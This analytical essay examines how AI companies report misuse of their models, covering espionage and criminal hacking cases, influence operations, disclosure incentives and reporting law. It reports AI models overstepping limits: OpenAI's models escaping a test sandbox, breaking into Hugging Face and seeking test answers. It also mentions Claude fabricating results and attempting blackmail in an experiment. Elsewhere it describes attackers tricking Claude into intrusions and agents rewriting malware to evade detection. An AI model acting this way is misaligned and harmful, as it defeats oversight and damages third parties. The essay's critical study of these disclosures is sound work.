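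Some critics found it suspicious that the hackers used Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said that a Chinese state group would more likely build its own system, and speculated that the hackers wanted the US government to notice them. But a group that used a private model would not have appeared in Anthropic's records. If the attribution is right, the case shows that one state group took the risk of using Claude, but not what state hackers usually choose.

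### Later support for the espionage case

Two weeks after the report appeared, Republican leaders of the US House Committee on Homeland Security invited Anthropic to testify. Their announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "partially autonomous" and drew on Anthropic's findings. The report was a focus of the December hearing, where Logan Graham of Anthropic testified, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

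The security organization MITRE has added the case to its public catalogue as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. The entry uses Anthropic's name for the group but describes it more cautiously than Anthropic does, as having a "likely China nexus". According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country doesn't support hacking.

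None of this is independent confirmation. The legislators relied on Anthropic's account, and a catalogue entry makes a case easier to find but does not confirm it. Better evidence would come from a victim, a government with its own intelligence, or a security firm that found the same attackers in a customer's network. SC Media noted at the time that such evidence can be slow to appear, because victims must finish their own investigations and governments are careful about naming other states.

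Google's exploit_agent makes Anthropic's account more plausible because it shows attackers using agents in a similar way, but it can't confirm what GTG-1002 did a year earlier.

### What changed in September 2026

Anthropic answered part of the criticism in its September 2026 collection, which lists indicators of compromise for several of its hacking cases. These include attackers' internet addresses and, in one case, the Telegram groups to which criminals sent stolen data.

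The collection's Russian espionage case, GTG-20006, also has some outside support. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that offered malware. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described this method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch.

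Microsoft's report supports the claim that somebody was using the method in real attacks, but it doesn't confirm what Anthropic says about AI. According to Anthropic, the group's agents watched for security products that detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected, while the human operator mainly adjusted the workflows. Only someone with access to the group's Claude records or machines could check that. Anthropic also published after Microsoft, so it may have used Microsoft's findings to interpret its own. Anthropic is more careful about attribution than it was in 2025. It calls its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group.

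Another case, GTG-10007, has no list of indicators, although its claims are among the most striking. Anthropic describes Chinese-speaking operators, two of them computer science undergraduates, who had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. The operators confirmed some flaws in their own lab, but Anthropic doesn't name the products or cite any confirmation from their makers. Google's zero-day case from May is easier to check because the software's maker knew about it.

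Anthropic says that in most of the operations it selected for the collection, AI carried out or directed the attack. Google found some of the same public tools in use. Both companies mention PentAGI, a freely available system of agents for testing security. Otto reports that Google saw such tools in activity against an American aerospace organization and targets across Asia. Together, the two companies' findings are better evidence that automated attacks are spreading than either company's cases would be alone.

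### Cases that outsiders found

Outside investigators sometimes find misuse that an AI company has missed. The Slovak security firm ESET was the first to identify PromptSpy, Android malware that sends descriptions of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model and receives instructions on where to tap. Google credits ESET with the discovery. Google's analysts then examined the malware and found further capabilities.

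Ukraine's government computer-emergency team, CERT-UA, had also reported PromptSteal before Google described it in November 2025. PromptSteal used an open model through Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, so OpenAI and Anthropic had no prompts to find. Google likewise had no Gemini prompts to find for the zero-day exploit of May 2026, which it discovered by examining criminals' code.

In these cases the attackers left the evidence in their software. Outsiders have a much harder time spotting AI that attackers used only to prepare an attack. The security firm Volexity tried in October 2025 and concluded with "a high degree of confidence" that a China-linked group was using language models. Its evidence included nonsensical decisions and the speed and variety of the campaigns, according to The Stack, which contrasted Volexity's published indicators with Anthropic's lack of them. OpenAI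 added evidence from its own users, reporting that those who had looked into DeepSeek through ChatGPT overlapped with a group that Volexity tracked. Together, the two reports make a stronger but less dramatic case than Anthropic's account of GTG-1002.

### Is faster the same as more capable?

Much of the disagreement about uplift comes from measuring different things. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, said in October 2025 that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News. Verizon's finding that hackers rarely sought help with uncommon techniques is also about novelty. Verizon warned that this finding might already be out of date.

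Anthropic counts speed, scale and depth as uplift in themselves. By that definition, a hacker who uses familiar techniques against 30 organizations instead of three has gained a great deal, though Verizon's measure would show no change. Klein estimated that the GTG-1002 campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. That roughly fits the 80–90% figure. If AI does that share of the work and every task takes a person equally long, one operator can do the work of five to ten people. But both numbers come from Anthropic, and neither includes the time it took to build the framework.

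The September cases give more detail on speed. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and Anthropic doesn't say how long similar break-ins took without AI, which is the comparison a claim about uplift most needs.

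There is also some evidence that AI helps attackers do things they couldn't do before, as well as do familiar things faster. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and broke into at least four sites with it. The case is an example of this if the activist couldn't have developed the exploit without Claude.

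However, counting attempted attacks can make AI look much more effective than counting break-ins would. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which is independent of the AI companies, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This supports Anthropic's view that speed matters and Verizon's that most techniques are familiar. The agency also found attackers using cheap open models and illicitly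 resold access, both of which make misuse harder for AI companies to trace.

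## Do the companies' interests shape what they publish?

The companies that publish these reports sell the AI, and some also sell security products. They have reasons both to make misuse look minor and to make it look alarming. If either motive influences a report, the effect should show in what the report contains.

| Motive | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit blame | Low impact, little uplift, and silence about attacks the company missed | Detailed accounts of successful attacks and failed safeguards |
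| Advertise the model's power | "Firsts", skilled attackers and a small human role | Admissions that the model performed badly |
| Sell defenses | Alarming findings next to products that address them | Advice that costs nothing or sends customers elsewhere |
| Influence policy | Cases and framing that match what the company wants from governments | Cases that embarrass friendly governments or help the company's opponents |

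A report can match one of these predictions and still be true. OpenAI's statement that its model gave hackers nothing they couldn't have found in public limits the company's blame, but an honest company would write the same if it were true. Statements that hurt the publisher are more informative. Critics disputed the technical claims in Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign, but Anthropic admitted in it that attackers had tricked Claude into breaking into real organizations. A company that only wanted to limit blame would have left that out. Anthropic also wrote that Claude had invented results, which makes its product look unreliable.

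### OpenAI's report on data centers

OpenAI had a direct stake in the subject of its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. The report describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, both probably Chinese. One criticized American data centers, and the other American tariffs and technology policy. Stargate, OpenAI's data center project with Oracle and SoftBank, calls for hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, according to Fortune (2025).

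The users in the first cluster, "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location with VPNs. They posed as Americans and asked for comments and comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Accounts that appeared to be fake then posted the material on X beside links to real news stories. OpenAI judged that the users probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The users had given ChatGPT their own work reports, which discussed how to build believable accounts and avoid detection. These reports are good evidence of an organized operation, although OpenAI did not name the company.

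The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", made political cartoons and specified that they should show President Trump but never Xi Jinping. The users' vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not tell which institution they worked for. OpenAI also connected the cluster to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. It based this connection on public behavior, such as accounts from both groups quoting the same unrelated post within a few hours. None of the accounts making the false claim seemed to have used ChatGPT to write it.

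OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category 1 of the Breakout Scale, the lowest, but its report gives no separate rating for the data center campaign. CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns, which implies a 2 for the data center campaign. That would fit OpenAI's statement that the campaign's posts appeared on several platforms. PC Gamer reported a 1 for the data center campaign and may have confused the two campaigns.

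Neither rating suggests any real influence. OpenAI itself reported "no evidence of meaningful breakout" and called the debate legitimate. Ben Nimmo, its principal investigator, told reporters that the debate predated the operation and that he saw no sign that the operation had succeeded. According to CyberScoop, he also called the views of many people on both sides "reasonable" and "sincerely held".

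But OpenAI explained why the case mattered in terms that suit its business. It wrote that the operators were testing messages opposing AI infrastructure, which it called "a foundation of US technological leadership". It compared the false claims about ChatGPT data to earlier Chinese campaigns against Western rare-earth companies, and argued that an attack on a company in a strategically important industry should raise concern.

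### How others used the report

The idea that China was behind opposition to data centers was already popular in the industry. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* reported that pro-AI groups blamed China and its proxies for waves of social media posts, but admitted they couldn't say how many came from China. The week before OpenAI published, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had written to the White House and the FBI, relying partly on a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group.

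Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the result "a convenient narrative" for technology companies, because it lets them present local opposition as foreign sabotage. On the day the report came out, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on the debate, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), cited the report the same day and promised to keep investigating. His statement was fairly careful. It acknowledged "legitimate questions about data centers" and said the campaigns had won no authentic engagement, a slightly stronger claim than OpenAI's own wording.

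Independent researchers had found little sign of a large campaign. Darren Linvill of Clemson University said "We haven't found much" in NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought the people talking about data centers were real and held real opinions. Graphika, a social media analysis company that had followed the subject for a year, told WIRED that "domestic US actors are leading the online anti-data center conversation". The exceptions it found were a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and some Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may exist only to make money. In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their communities, a majority too large for a few unpopular posts on X to explain.

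None of this contradicts OpenAI, which described a small, failed operation that researchers looking at the whole debate could easily miss. Anyone can see the posts on X, and X suspended accounts in the network behind the data-leak claims without relying on OpenAI's assessment. So the basic facts are probably right, though outsiders can't check the prompts or the evidence about the Chinese company.

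The choice of theme is easier to question, because OpenAI could have put the same users' other activities in the title. Users in the data center cluster also tried to harass Chinese dissidents. Users in the tariff cluster produced antisemitic comments and asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring "key persons" on social media. OpenAI reported all of this, but its introduction and conclusion are mostly about attacks on American AI and on OpenAI itself.

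OpenAI may have chosen this case because it was new, which is a normal reason to publish one. It had already covered the harassment of Chinese dissidents in February, whereas an OpenAI official said this seemed to be its first China-linked case about data centers, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). OpenAI also regularly publishes operations with ratings this low. But novelty doesn't explain why it described data centers the way someone arguing for more of them would. A better test of the policy motive would be whether OpenAI published a separate report on a foreign network that secretly promoted American data centers.

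Others exaggerated despite OpenAI's caution. In late August, Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) cited the June findings to support its story, though it acknowledged that the campaigns had failed to catch on and that real people were filling local council meetings.

### Selling defenses, advertising models

*Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google's announcement of its November 2026 threat findings, openly combines research and sales. Its summary line mentions the shift toward autonomous attacks, then offers a Gemini-based product, Google AI Threat Defense, as a remedy. This is what we would expect if the motive to sell defenses shaped the announcement.

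Google's sales motive doesn't make its findings false. Investigators had recovered code and victim data for exploit_agent, the automated system at the center of the findings. Google was also already selling security services in January 2025, when its findings were much milder, so the sales motive alone doesn't explain why its conclusions became more alarming. It may, however, affect which remedies Google emphasizes. Because exploit_agent targeted computers that hadn't installed a recent security update, installing updates quickly would also protect against it, whoever sells the software.

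Anthropic's possible gain is less direct. In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, a column for the news site Semafor, Jones (2025) argued that in AI marketing, "the more apocalyptic the better". On this view, the espionage report advertised Claude by implying that Chinese state hackers preferred it to Chinese models such as DeepSeek, and by presenting Anthropic as the responsible company that tells the public. Jones observed that earlier disclosures, including an experiment in which Claude attempted blackmail, had strengthened Anthropic's reputation for transparency.

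The column gives no sales figures or surveys to support this, and it includes evidence against its argument. Jones cites research suggesting that scandals make customers less likely to buy, and that repeated or vague disclosures can make people skeptical. Anthropic did face complaints that its report was vague. Even if the report helped sales, that wouldn't show that Anthropic published it for that reason.

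The espionage report gives mixed evidence of an advertising motive. Its claim to a "first", its emphasis on the small human role and the looser wording on Anthropic's website fit that motive, but its account of Claude's mistakes does not. A company's wish to look transparent can also improve its reports. If complaints about missing indicators of compromise led Anthropic to publish some in September 2026, concern for its reputation made its reports more useful.

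The research firm Forrester defended the companies in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*. It argued that the security industry had complained about secrecy for years, and that some of its members then dismissed AI companies for disclosing something. It warned that security teams that ignore the reports miss useful information. Forrester also acknowledged the commercial motive, writing, "It is marketing, and we can't forget that". It explained that businesses hesitate to buy AI they don't trust, and that the reports are meant to show that the vendor caught and stopped the misuse.

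Forrester also has an interest in these reports, since it advises security teams and ends its analysis by offering clients a guidance session. It recommends using the reports as "ammo" for bigger security budgets. So the people best placed to judge the reports may benefit from repeating the alarming parts.

The worry that openness can make a company look worse is better supported. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes, so vendors with mature disclosure programs become more visible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, treats figures from OpenAI and Anthropic as partly a measure of how much those companies invest in detection. A company that looks harder and publishes more can therefore appear to have a bigger problem than a competitor that does neither.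 This is a good reason not to rank companies by their number of published cases, but a weaker reply to critics who asked Anthropic for logs and technical evidence, because those critics wanted more disclosure.

### Which countries appear

If political interests affect which cases companies publish, the countries named in the reports may show it. OpenAI's May 2024 report covered operations from China, Iran and Russia and one by STOIC, an Israeli company, according to Atlas News (2024). For the October 2024 report, CyberScoop listed China, Russia, Iran, Rwanda and Vietnam, among others. The table counts a country whenever OpenAI thought an operation probably came from there, whether or not OpenAI blamed the government.

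| OpenAI publication | Origins include |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea |
| May 2024 | China, Russia, Iran, Israel |
| October 2024 | China, Russia, Iran, Rwanda, Vietnam |
| February 2025 | China, Cambodia |
| June 2025 | China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia, Philippines |
| October 2025 | China, Russia |
| February 2026 | China, Russia, Cambodia |
| June 2026 | China |
| July 2026 | Cambodia |
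| August 2026 | Russia |
| October 2026 | Russia, Iran |

China and Russia each appear in at least eight of the eleven publications, Iran in at least five, and Cambodia, because of its scam centers, in at least four. Israel and the Philippines, both American allies, also appear, but the Israeli case involved a private company and the Philippine one was comment spam. None of the operations listed here was run by the American government or an allied one.

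In November 2022, Meta reported removing a network of fake accounts with links to people associated with the US military. That case predates ChatGPT's release, but it shows that an American company can find an American operation and report it publicly.

Some of the imbalance probably has innocent causes. China, Russia and Iran run many covert campaigns, and outside security firms that follow them pass on tips. OpenAI also doesn't offer its services in China or Russia, so users there have to hide their location, which breaks OpenAI's rules and may draw attention to accounts that would otherwise look ordinary. But the restriction should also push some Chinese and Russian operators toward other models, which would reduce their share of OpenAI's cases. American agencies can buy access openly, and OpenAI might not treat what they do with it as misuse.

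OpenAI is also open about which governments it wants to help. It wrote in its February 2025 report that it publishes these cases to support "U.S. and allied governments", industry partners and others. Its reports often begin with the danger from authoritarian regimes. A company with that purpose may look less hard for covert operations by the governments it supports. It isn't possible to tell from the count whether OpenAI found none, didn't look or decided not to publish.

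### Evidence from older threat reports

Computer-security firms face similar incentives, and researchers have studied their reports in more detail. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, of which security firms had published 629 and independent research centers 71. The researchers expected firms to prefer cases with an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker, because these best advertise the firms' skill. They expected activists, journalists and charities to receive little attention as a result, since these groups can't afford expensive protection and attackers can often hack them with simple methods.

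Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed threats to civil society, and only 22 made them the main subject. When the firms attributed attacks on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases (88%). In the independent reports, those three countries accounted for only 6 of 17 attributions. The rest were to other states, such as Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, several of them American partners.

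A low percentage doesn't prove neglect by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society. The study therefore also examined individual hacking groups, including APT28, the Russian military group that later used PromptSteal. In one of APT28's phishing campaigns, civil society made up 21% of the targets and governments 24%. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society, and two made it a priority. This is stronger evidence that firms left out victims they could have reported.

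The independent reports are not a neutral standard, as the paper acknowledges, because the centers that published them concentrate on civil society. Many came from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that Deibert founded. The comparison still shows that other cases existed, which is all it needs to show.

The finding about civil society may not apply to AI companies. OpenAI earns nothing from protecting the victims in its reports, yet it has repeatedly described the harassment of Chinese dissidents. The skew toward America's rivals seems more relevant, since it appears in OpenAI's reports too. It would be useful to check whether OpenAI also reports the harassment of dissidents from countries friendly to the United States.

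### What the law requires and what reviewers can see

Laws could reduce the companies' control over what becomes public, but those in force in 2026 did little to reduce it in cases of misuse. An incident in July showed how narrow these laws were. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible for the break-in, which happened during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models had escaped from an isolated test environment and searched for the test's answers.

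Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI may not have had to report even this. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define the same way. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

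Most cases in threat-intelligence reports would not meet those definitions either. A romance scam or a network of fake accounts rarely causes physical injury or a billion dollars of damage, and the definitions cover a model that deceives its developer, not a user who deceives a model. Even for a reportable incident, a company has to provide little more than a date and a short summary. Publishing misuse cases therefore remained largely voluntary, and the companies kept most of the control over which cases they published and in how much detail. Arnold and Llerena add that under a voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. They recommend broader reporting duties, powers for authorities to investigate, and confidentiality for sensitive details.

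OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face is also a poor test of whether the company volunteers bad news, because the victim had already made the break-in public. If OpenAI had stayed silent, someone else might have identified it as the source.

An outside reviewer with access to unpublished material can check more than readers of the published reports can. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company didn't intend. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. However, after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR had a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than it would have formed from the published evidence. The review covered Claude's own behavior and not misuse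 by hackers or scammers, but a similar review could compare the misuse cases Anthropic publishes with those it holds back.
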